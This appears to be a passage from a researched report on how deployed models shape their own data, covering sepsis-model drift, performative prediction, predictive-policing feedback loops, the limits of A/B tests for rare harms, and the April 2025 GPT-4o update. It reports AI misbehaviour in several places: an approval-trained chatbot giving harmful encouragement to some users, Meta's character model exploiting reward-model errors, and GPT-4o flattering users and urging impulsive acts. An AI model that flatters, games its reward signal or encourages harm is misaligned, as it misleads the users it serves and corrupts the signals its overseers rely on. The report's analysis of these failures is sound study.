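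The same report describes a larger change, from conversations to agents that carry out long tasks. A year earlier, people mostly used Claude by chatting with it. The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds, while the median session that does so in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agents, has a single human prompt. On a five-point scale of how much the AI decides for itself, Claude Code sessions score an average of 0.37 points higher than chats. About two-thirds of that gap arises because people delegate more when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they use the two products for different things.

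This shift changes what a rate of harm measures. Someone who gives one instruction may see only the result, and so may have fewer chances to notice a mistake than someone who exchanges 13 messages. A session with an agent can also involve many actions. If the rate of harm per action stayed constant while the number of actions per session grew, the rate per session would rise, so a rate per conversation from 2025 is not comparable with a rate per session from 2026.

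### Sepsis models before and after

Usage studies show that inputs drift, but they rarely measure whether a model's answers got worse. Hospitals can measure this because doctors later establish which patients had the disease. The best-known example is a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

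*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, while raising alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. This was much worse than Epic had reported, but it does not establish that the model had deteriorated, since it may have performed this badly at Michigan from the start.

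*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first Covid case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, which left a sicker group behind, but that cannot explain the whole rise. Having 3,525 fewer patients, even if none of them would have set off an alert, would have raised the share only to 14% (953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients). The additional 410 alerts a day must reflect a change in who was in hospital or how ill they were.

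It is less clear whether those alerts were wrong. Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and explain that Covid had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is a change in P(y|x). One of them chaired the committee that decided to switch the model off. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that even correct alerts can disrupt a hospital short of resources. The counts show a large drift in the model's inputs and alerts, but the evidence that the relationship between fever and sepsis changed is the judgement of the people who ran the model.

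A newer study, Kopanitsa's *Validation is not enough* (2026), also measured accuracy. It followed four prediction systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds.

| What the system predicts | AUROC before release | AUROC after the first six months | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope after the first six months |
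|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match the actual ones, so that 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk fall ill. A calibration slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates differences in risk between patients. If the sepsis model's slope and its other published calibration figure describe a single fitted line, patients with a stated risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 63%. The model's calibration also worsened before its AUROC fell much. Within six months of release, its slope had fallen to 0.86, while its AUROC had gone only from 0.80 to 0.79, so a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late.

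The most likely reason the sepsis model's calibration got worse is that more of its inputs went missing or arrived late, not that the patients changed. The link between worse calibration and missing inputs was more than nine times as strong as the link with patient demographics, and the link with late inputs was nearly seven times as strong. For example, vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly absent when the model made its prediction. But these are correlations within one organisation, and two things that both get worse over the same two years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa also measured the models' errors, not what happened to patients because of them.

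*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports such a decline in numbers of patients. It tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier patients.

A model's performance doesn't always decline over time. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Its AUROC was 0.860 in the training period and averaged 0.875 from 2018 to 2023 without retraining, though it had periods of weaker performance, mostly between 2020 and 2022. The model did become worse at forecasting the total number of beds, with an average daily error of 7.4 beds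 compared with almost none in training. Like the sepsis system, it could still rank patients after its absolute numbers had become inaccurate. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months didn't raise it further.

Drift also affects some groups more than others. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that when researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 and over and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. An average across all patients would have hidden much of this difference.

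Epic has since replaced its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at four health systems, after each had adjusted it to its own past patients. It achieved AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the score at which it detected 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so an alert threshold that is safe in one hospital could be a poor choice in another. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

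### When a model changes its own data

Some drift happens only because a model was deployed, unlike the drift that Covid caused at the Michigan hospital. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the paper, D(θ) stands for the data that appear once a company deploys a model with settings θ, and different settings would produce different data.

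A successful medical warning can make a model appear less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat half of the 100, including 20 of those 40, and the treatment works for 12 of the 20. Only 28 patients then deteriorate, so the model's warnings appear to be correct 28% of the time instead of 40%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* examines this problem, which gets harder when other causes, such as a new standard of care, also change who receives treatment. If the hospital retrained the model on these records, the model would underestimate the danger of the warning signs because treatment had prevented some of the harm. It would then flag fewer patients, and some who needed treatment would not get it.

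The right response therefore depends on what caused the drift. Retraining usually helps when the cause is outside the model, but when the model caused the drift, retraining repeats the feedback loop. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) offers a way to tell the two apart, using a method that looks in a data stream for drift caused by the model's own predictions.

### When does retraining settle down?

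Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when a company repeatedly retrains its model. At each step, the company picks the settings that would have worked best on the data its current model produced, deploys them, and collects new data.

Suppose a company adjusts how warm its chatbot is to match what users prefer. People with no experience of chatbots want a warmth of 1, and each point of warmth they get used to raises what they want by half a point. The company measures their preference, retrains to match it, and measures again:

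**next warmth = 1 + 0.5 × last warmth**

The warmth rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, halving its distance to 2 each time. It stops changing at 2, because users of a chatbot with a warmth of 2 want that same warmth. The table shows what happens if users respond more strongly, or if they tire of warmth and want less of it the more they get.

| Effect of one extra point on what users want | Warmth over four versions | Result |
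|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| +1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Keeps rising |
| +1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Rises faster and faster |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | Settles at 0.67 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Switches back and forth |

The loop settles if the effect is smaller than one point in either direction. On a real platform, a runaway loop continues until it reaches whatever extreme the product or its users allow.

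Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this rule. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

**ε < γ / β**

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how strongly the slope of the error responds to a change in the data or the settings. In the example γ equals β, so the limit is 1. The theorem also requires the error to vary smoothly. If these conditions don't hold, retraining may never settle. This happens in one case where the outcome flips as soon as the prediction crosses one half. A navigation app could behave the same way. It predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road. The app then learns that the road is clear and stops predicting a jam, so the drivers return.

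A stable point fits the data that the model produces, but it may not be a good point, because different settings might have produced better data. If the model's influence on the data is weak enough, the stable settings are close to the best ones. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the influence is weak enough for retraining to converge, and it converges to the point with the *highest* error. In the warmth example, the company would satisfy its users perfectly at a warmth of 2 but still not know whether that was good for them.

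*When Predictions Shape Reality* notes in its review of this research that the stable point can also depend on where the process began. The paper describes a remedy, which is to slow retraining and prevent large jumps between versions. In the warmth example, moving only halfway to the new target would immediately stop the switching between 1 and 0, because the next version would be at 0.5, which is also what users would then want. But it would only delay the runaway cases. With an effect of 1.2, each half-step still leaves users wanting more warmth than they have.

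The chatbot usage studies record how topics change, but they don't vary the model, so they can't show how much of that change it caused. Without knowing the size of that effect, we can't tell from these studies whether the loop between a chatbot and its users' habits settles close to where it started or far away.

### Patrols that find crime where they look

A loop can also go wrong when the model doesn't influence the world but decides which part of it people observe. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. Police then record crime where they go, and the software learns from those records.

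Their model has one officer and two areas. Each ball in an urn represents a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day somebody draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Discovery is fair, since the officer finds crime in each area at its true rate. Residents don't report any crimes.

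If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the initial balls and early luck rather than on the crime rates. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, any split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, all patrols end up in B. When patrols are split evenly, 52.4% of newly recorded crimes come from B, which is its fair share. But these records send the officer to B more often, and once 60% of patrols go there, 62.3% of new records come from B, because the difference in patrols multiplies the difference in crime rates.

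That result holds for an infinitely long run, and even getting close to it would take a very long time. If we ignore chance, area B's recorded crimes would have to grow to about 31 billion times their initial number before it received 90% of the patrols. With rates of 10% and 15%, they would have to grow to 729 times that number. Small differences between areas therefore matter less in practice than unequal records at the start.

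Such records can be extremely unequal between areas. Ensign and colleagues simulated policing in Oakland, California, using historical drug records and separate estimates of drug use. The area with the most records had 609, 87 times as many as a randomly chosen area with 7, but estimated drug use differed by a factor of only 1.6. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols that the urn model sent to the area with the most records moved towards 100%, when its fair share was 61%. Old records gradually disappeared in this version, which probably made patrols concentrate there faster, although the researchers report similar results when old records were kept.

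Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where police patrol. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the urn formula sends about 53.6% of patrols to the area with the 11% rate, close to its fair share of 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas with the most records, the formula sends about 60% to the busier one, whose fair share is 56.7%. Real software may do worse than the formula. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial product that police in Los Angeles have used, the loop seemed to persist even with many reported crimes.

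The researchers removed the feedback loop by discarding some of the crime records. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records reflect the crime rates rather than the patrols. This filter required no changes to PredPol itself, and with it the predictions fluctuated around the correct split. Sending officers out at random would also work, but it would ignore what the police already know.

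These results come from simulations with generous assumptions. If residents of one area report less crime because they distrust the police, the reports are biased too and the filter may fail. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime. If they did, heavy patrolling would reduce the crime recorded in an area, which could partly correct the loop.

### How to break a loop

A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos or articles to show, has the same gap in its data as the police, because it records clicks only on what it displays. Suppose viewers click on 10% of cooking clips and 11% of news clips, and the system shows each kind in proportion to its past clicks. This is the same process as the urn, so in the long run the system would show only news. The calculation assumes that tastes stay fixed, nobody gets bored and nobody uses the search box. Boredom would shift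 the mix back towards cooking, while habit would shift it further towards news. Perdomo and colleagues count recommendations among performative predictions because they shape what people like, and so what people consume.

One remedy is exploration. If the system fills 5% of its slots at random and learns only from those, both kinds of clip appear equally often in its data, and the clicks arrive in the true ratio of 10 to 11. However, some recommendations are worse, and the sample is smaller and noisier. Data collected independently of the model can also help, as residents' crime reports do. A chatbot company receives ratings only for replies that its model wrote, from people who still use it. It could also show raters replies that its model would rarely write, or ask former users why they left.

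These methods correct what a company observes but don't undo the changes its model has caused in users. If a warm chatbot has taught people to want more warmth, a survey of a perfectly random sample will accurately measure the new preference, and a company that trains on the results will continue the feedback loop. To detect this kind of change, the company has to compare those users with similar people who never had the warmer version. It also has to aim for something other than matching current preferences if it wants to stop the change.

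A hospital could learn the risk to untreated patients by withholding a random selection of its sepsis alerts, but some of the patients affected might die. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* therefore turns to causal inference, which uses ordinary records to estimate what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

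## Which harms does an A/B test miss?

A/B tests can miss much of the harm that feedback loops might cause, because that harm is rare or slow to appear and the tests are built to find small changes in common behaviour. They are still the best evidence companies have about what a change does to people, because a chatbot company can usually withhold a new version from a random group of users without endangering anyone. A hospital can't easily justify withholding sepsis alerts in the same way.

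### How a platform experiment works

Software typically assigns users to groups by applying a hash function to each user's ID. This formula gives results that look random but never change for the same ID, so users keep the same version throughout the test. Apart from the version they see, the groups differ only by chance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes this procedure at RedNote, a Chinese social media app, which gave each version of its AI search 10% of live traffic.

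The versions also have to run at the same time. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2018) describes tests of a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa, where the mix of users changed with the hour, the weekday and the school holidays. A version tested in July could have scored differently from one tested in September just because more children were talking to it.

The company chooses a main metric that the new version should improve. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta runs an A/B test for every model update, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and reads the results after a week. The main metrics are engagement breadth, which reflects how many people use the characters and how regularly, and engagement depth, which is how much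 active users use them. Meta checks safety separately, with automated tests and red teaming that a model must pass before release.

Companies also set guardrail metrics, which must not worsen even if the main metric improves. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) combines guardrail and main metrics in a rule under which a company releases a new version only if a main metric improves, no metric gets significantly worse, the experiment passes its quality checks, and every guardrail metric is "non-inferior". A metric is non-inferior if the data rule out any decline larger than a margin set in advance. Non-inferiority is much stricter than finding no significant decline, because small tests rarely detect significant declines.

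A good guardrail metric can detect when an apparent success is really a failure. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test of a new support assistant that offered to connect users to human staff less often than the old one. The share of users who reached a human barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the new assistant was mostly making fewer unnecessary offers rather than leaving people who needed help stuck.

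### How many users does it take to detect a rare harm?

The answer depends on two standards. Power is the chance that a test detects a change that is really there, and companies usually aim for 80%. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives the standard formula for both. For an event that either happens to a user or doesn't, with a share p₁ of users affected under the old version and p₂ under the new one, each group needs this many users:

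**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many users.

| What changes | Old version | New version | Users needed per group | Share of 800 million users |
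|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 50% | 51% | 39,000 | 0.005% |
| A harm to 7 users in 10,000 | 0.07% | 0.105% | 112,000 | 0.014% |
| A harm to 1 user in a million | 1 per million | 1.5 per million | 78 million | 10% |

The 0.07% figure is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Both harms in the table rise by half. For any rare harm that rises by half, the formula simplifies to about 78 ÷ p₁, so the test needs about 78 harmed people in the old group and 118 in the new one, however rare the harm is. A larger increase takes fewer harmed people to detect. If a harm doubles, about 24 in the old group and 47 in the new one are enough.

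A company with 800 million users can therefore detect the 0.07% harm by testing a tiny fraction of them, but a smaller company, or a large one early in a test, often cannot. The support assistant had only about 1,300 people in each group when the researchers reported its first results, so a harm that affects 0.07% of users would have reached about one person in each group. Even the assistant's main benefit, a 5.1-point rise in the share of users who solved their own problem, was uncertain at that size. The plausible range ran from a 2-point fall to a 12-point rise.

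With 10,000 users per group, a test would detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.105% only about one time in eight. If the company requires only that no guardrail metric get statistically significantly worse, the version passes about seven times in eight. If it requires non-inferiority with a sensible margin, the version usually fails, because the test has too few users to rule out a large increase. The company then has to extend the test or accept the uncertainty.

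These calculations assume that the company detects every case of harm and has no false alarms. If it learns of only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many users, or 1.1 million per group for the 0.07% harm. False alarms can increase the number even more. If a classifier catches 80% of affected users but also flags 1% of everyone else, the share of users it flags would rise only from 1.055% to 1.083%, and the company would need 2.2 million users per group.

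For years, some platforms treated the rarest harms as unmeasurable, but methods have improved. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) said that severe but rare problems such as child safety could not be measured by prevalence, the share of all content that breaks a given rule. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a large language model labels a random sample of content to estimate how often content with a given classifier score breaks the rules. The method then applies this relationship to much larger logs. In typical tests, it can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in rare violations.

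That is far better than counting confirmed cases, which by the formula above would take about 9 million users per group to detect a 5% rise in a harm that affects 0.07% of users. But the method works for posts that a model can judge one at a time, and a chatbot conversation that slowly strengthens a false belief may contain no single message that breaks a rule.

### How an average can hide harm

A test can have enough users and still hide harm to a minority. Suppose a new version raises approval by 1 point among 98% of users and lowers it by 10 points among the other 2%:

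**0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78**

The company sees a gain of 0.78 points and releases the version. Williams and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a chatbot on user approval. It gave harmful encouragement to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it and good advice to the rest.

A company may already have enough data to find such a loss. If approval in the minority falls from 80% to 70%, a test needs only about 290 of these users per group to detect it, or about 14,500 users per group overall if the minority makes up 2%. Identifying the affected users is harder. A company can easily compare countries, languages or age groups, but it may have no label for people who are unusually dependent on a chatbot.

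Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If a company checks 50 groups at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It can use a much stricter level of 0.1% for each group, but then it needs about 630 of the affected users per group instead of 290. A large platform can easily meet that requirement, so the risk of false alarms is a weak reason not to check groups separately.

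A company also has to define the groups by what users did before the test, because the new version can change who belongs to a group defined by behavior during the test. Meta's engagement depth has this weakness, since it averages only over people who used the characters. Suppose 50 people talk for ten minutes a day and 50 for two, an average of six minutes. If the new version drives away half of the light users, the average among the remaining 75 people rises to 7.3 minutes, although nobody talks for longer. Meta's measure of breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both measures.

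Company research often doesn't analyze subgroups separately. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Meta researchers Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied 27 experiments on a deployed assistant without breaking down the results by language, location or type of user. They warn that a version that helped an under-represented group could be rejected without the benefit appearing in any of their metrics. The metrics could also miss harm to such a group.

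### Harms that take longer than the test

Like Meta's tests of its AI characters, the experiments described by Li and colleagues produced results after seven days. A week covers weekdays and a weekend, and a short test lets the next one start sooner. But a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot over two months will look like a satisfied customer in the first week.

A longer test would help only if the version stayed in use long enough. Meta released eight versions of the model behind its characters between August 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks. A harm that takes longer than that to develop builds up over several versions, so no test of one version against the next would measure all of it.

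Some tests exclude the people with the longest exposure. Serban and colleagues discarded ratings from anyone who had already rated the chatbot, because an earlier good or bad conversation could influence the next score. This made the comparison cleaner but limited it to first impressions. That was reasonable for a small-talk competition in 2017, but a test for dependence would need to study those returning users.

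### Harms that fall on other people

An A/B test assumes that the version one person receives doesn't affect the outcomes of people in the other group. Chatbots can break this assumption. Suppose a new version makes users more likely to send cruel messages, and the recipients are spread evenly between the two groups. Both groups then receive the same number of extra cruel messages, so the test shows no difference in how many people are hurt. The test also misses harm to people who don't use the chatbot, including many women whose photographs Grok's users sexualized.

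Effects can also spread through what people write. If a social network promotes angry posts to some users, people may learn to write angrier ones, which users in both groups then see. The control group changes too, so the difference between the groups understates the total effect. A company can reduce the problem by giving everyone in the same town, school or workplace the same version. But people in the same town influence each other, so a test that assigns a hundred whole towns provides much less evidence than one that assigns their residents individually.

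### When engagement and users' own judgement disagree

Some harms can improve the metric a company uses. A user who grows dependent on a chatbot returns more often, so the dependence appears in a test as higher retention. Chai's live tests could miss this kind of harm because they compared chatbots by engagement.

The best evidence that engagement can conflict with what people want comes from a study of Twitter. In 2023 the site ranked posts by how likely a user was to reply, repost, linger or react in other ways. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the ten tweets the algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants went through all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them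 feel, whether its author was angry or hostile to the other political side, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

| Effect of engagement ranking, compared with the most recent tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
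| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Most of these effects are small to moderate relative to the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of ratings. Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a company that judged success by time spent would keep it. But users valued the tweets it selected only slightly more than the most recent tweets overall, and they valued the political tweets it selected less than the most recent political ones.

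With the engagement ranking, readers felt more of all four emotions the study measured: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test for retention and unhappy people might leave. Since anger rose anyway, retention seems to be an unreliable guardrail against it.

Each participant in the study rated tweets from both feeds, so it was not an A/B test, which would have assigned each user to one feed or the other. This is a good way to compare the content, but it can't show how months with either feed would affect users. The effects may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Guess and others on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. The results apply to chatbots only by analogy, because a chatbot writes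 its own answers instead of ranking other people's posts.

Asking users what they want would also miss some harms. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. On Claude.ai, people gave higher ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, so a satisfaction survey could miss the same harm as a test of engagement.

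Engagement can also determine which versions are tested at all. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then used it with other signals to predict the results of A/B tests before they ran. In 113 later comparisons, the predictions never had the wrong direction when the A/B test had a clear result. Meta uses these predictions to choose which training checkpoints and system prompts to test on real users. Most of these choices are between similar models, however, and for those there is only weak evidence that the predictions work better than the classifier alone.

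The researchers state that "engagement is not user welfare" and that the six-hour measure doesn't distinguish users who return because the answer helped from those who return because it didn't. They recommend human review before any launch decision. But reviewers see only the versions they are given, and if hundreds of candidates have already been filtered by predicted engagement, a calmer and less engaging version may never reach them.

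### Why the number of updates matters

A company that releases many updates gives rare failures many chances to occur. Suppose each update has a 10% chance of a regression, a change for the worse, that the company doesn't notice. The chance that twenty updates produce at least one is:

**1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88**

The 10% is invented, and the formula assumes that a regression in one update doesn't change the chance of a regression in another. Real updates often go through the same tests and share the same blind spots. Suppose half of all companies have tests that miss nothing, and the other half miss a regression in 20% of updates. The average is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen company has at least one unnoticed regression in twenty updates falls to 49%. The expected number remains two, because companies with poor tests average four, so shared blind spots concentrate the harm in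 fewer companies without reducing the total.

Small regressions can also add up when each is too small for a single test to realistically detect. If each update raises a harm by 2%, twenty updates raise it by 49%. If the harm starts at 0.07% of users, detecting the first 2% rise would take about 57 million users per group, while comparing the twentieth version directly with the original would take about 118,000 per group. Most companies never make that comparison because they test each new version against the current one.

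### How many experiments does OpenAI run?

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and turns features on and off for chosen users (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). OpenAI was already a customer and said that owning Statsig would help it "accelerate experimentation". It paid $1.1 billion in shares, according to Crouse's *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications* (2025). Statsig's founder, Vijaye Raji, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT, including the integrity team.

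It is unclear how many tests OpenAI has run since. In an undated endorsement on Statsig's *Test, launch and optimize your AI products*, OpenAI's Paul Ellwood credits the software with helping the company reach "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users". Statsig (2025) reported in December that its platform had 2.5 times as many experiments and feature gates as a year earlier. A feature gate is a switch that controls who can use a function, so not every gate is an experiment. The figure also covers thousands of customers, and some of the growth came from new ones.

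Setting up and judging experiments is also getting easier. OpenAI has connected Statsig to Codex, its coding agent. Product staff can ask Codex to create an experiment, extend it to half of all users, or recommend whether to release the change based on the results and guardrail metrics. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that devises new strategies for recommender systems. Its developers tested these strategies on 10% of live traffic against strategies designed by human experts.

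When a platform runs several hundred experiments a year, even a small risk per experiment matters. If 300 experiments each had an independent 1% chance of causing an unnoticed regression, the chance of at least one such regression would be 95%. But running more experiments doesn't necessarily cause more harm, since most test minor changes and many end without a release.

### Why A/B tests still reduce harm

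Without a test, a company would have to either release a change to everyone at once or not release it. Suppose a new version raises the share of users who suffer a particular harm from 0.07% to 0.105%. Releasing it to 800 million people would harm 280,000 more of them, while testing it on 1% would harm 2,800 more. The test group of 8 million would easily be large enough to detect the increase if the company measured it.

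Live tests can also contradict favourable offline results. Meta's reward model rated replies from the company's twelfth character model above its predecessor's an unusually high 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. In the A/B test, however, engagement breadth hardly changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat win rates above 65% as a warning. Meta could see the problem because it was measuring engagement, but the main results would not have shown a similar decline in users' judgement or independence.

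An A/B test is only as good as its metrics and the decisions based on its results. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in its A/B test, but OpenAI later had to withdraw it. Better experimental design can correct some of these weaknesses, and it often costs little compared with training a model.

### Holdout groups and repeated checks

A holdout group is a random set of users who don't receive a change until months or years after everyone else. Twitter kept about 1% of its users on the chronological timeline after it introduced a ranked one in 2016. A holdout group can reveal slow harms and measure the combined effect of many small updates. In the example of twenty updates that each raise a harm by 2%, a holdout comparison would detect the combined 49% increase with 118,000 users per group.

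Keeping a whole chatbot unchanged for a holdout group is harder than keeping a timeline unchanged. The company would have to run an old model alongside its successors, and holdout users might notice that others have a better product and leave, which would distort the comparison. Withholding safety improvements, such as a better response to users in acute distress, would also be hard to defend. It would be more practical to withhold a single element. For six months, a company could give 1% of users a chatbot without memory, or one trained without a reward based on thumbs ratings, and then survey both groups.

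For fast and severe harms, a company needs to look at the results before the test ends. But each look is another chance for a false alarm. If the company checks a test every day for a week at the usual 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference about 17% of the time even when none exists. Sequential testing keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

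This lets a company stop a clearly dangerous version within a day or two. Stopping early because the main metric looks good is riskier. The retention result in the earlier table needs 39,000 users per group, and a test that ended at that size would have only a 38% chance of detecting a rise in harm from 0.07% to 0.105%. Early results can also overstate benefits. The support assistant's apparent gain of 5.1 points shrank when more users joined the test. A sensible rule would be to stop early for harm, but to declare success only once the guardrail metrics have enough data.

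### Should users have to consent?

People in an A/B test usually don't know they are in one. Companies rely on terms of service that few users read. In 2012 Facebook changed the feeds of almost 700,000 people for a week to test whether seeing fewer cheerful or gloomy posts would affect what they wrote. When the results came out two years later, many users objected because Facebook hadn't asked for their permission.

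The usual defence of running A/B tests without consent is that releasing a change to everyone also exposes people to it without asking, and exposes far more of them. This is persuasive when the company has no reason to think either version is worse, as with two menu layouts. It is much weaker when the company suspects that one version makes people more dependent or more certain of false beliefs, because the test then exposes people to a risk the company has already identified.

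Requiring consent makes the results less representative. Participants in the Twitter audit agreed to install a browser extension and answer questions about roughly 20 tweets. About 53% of them were between 18 and 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Opt-in tests of chatbots would probably attract an unrepresentative group too.

A company could instead vary the requirement with the risk, testing routine changes without asking but asking permission for studies of mood, dependence or belief, as Phang and colleagues recommend for emotional well-being. A randomised test with an early stopping rule is easier to justify when the change is meant to protect people and the company doesn't know whether it works, provided the control group keeps at least the protection it already had.

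## Why did testing fail to stop the ChatGPT update of April 2025?

In April 2025, a new version of GPT-4o scored well on OpenAI's automated tests and pleased users in an A/B test, but some of the staff who talked with it thought something was wrong. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged them to act impulsively.

Most of what is known about the decision comes from OpenAI's review, published on 2 May 2025, and a New York Times investigation published that November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

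### How OpenAI chose the update

The first warning came in March, before the update was final, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. By April, the product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success.

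Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each made slightly differently, to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the reporters.

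Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in a "vibe check" and thought it felt off. Its responses did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some testers worried about the model's tone and style and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a test result. Overruling a vague unease is a smaller mistake than overruling a warning about a known risk, and sycophancy was a known risk because OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited it.

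Managers then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. They launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

### The rollout and the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

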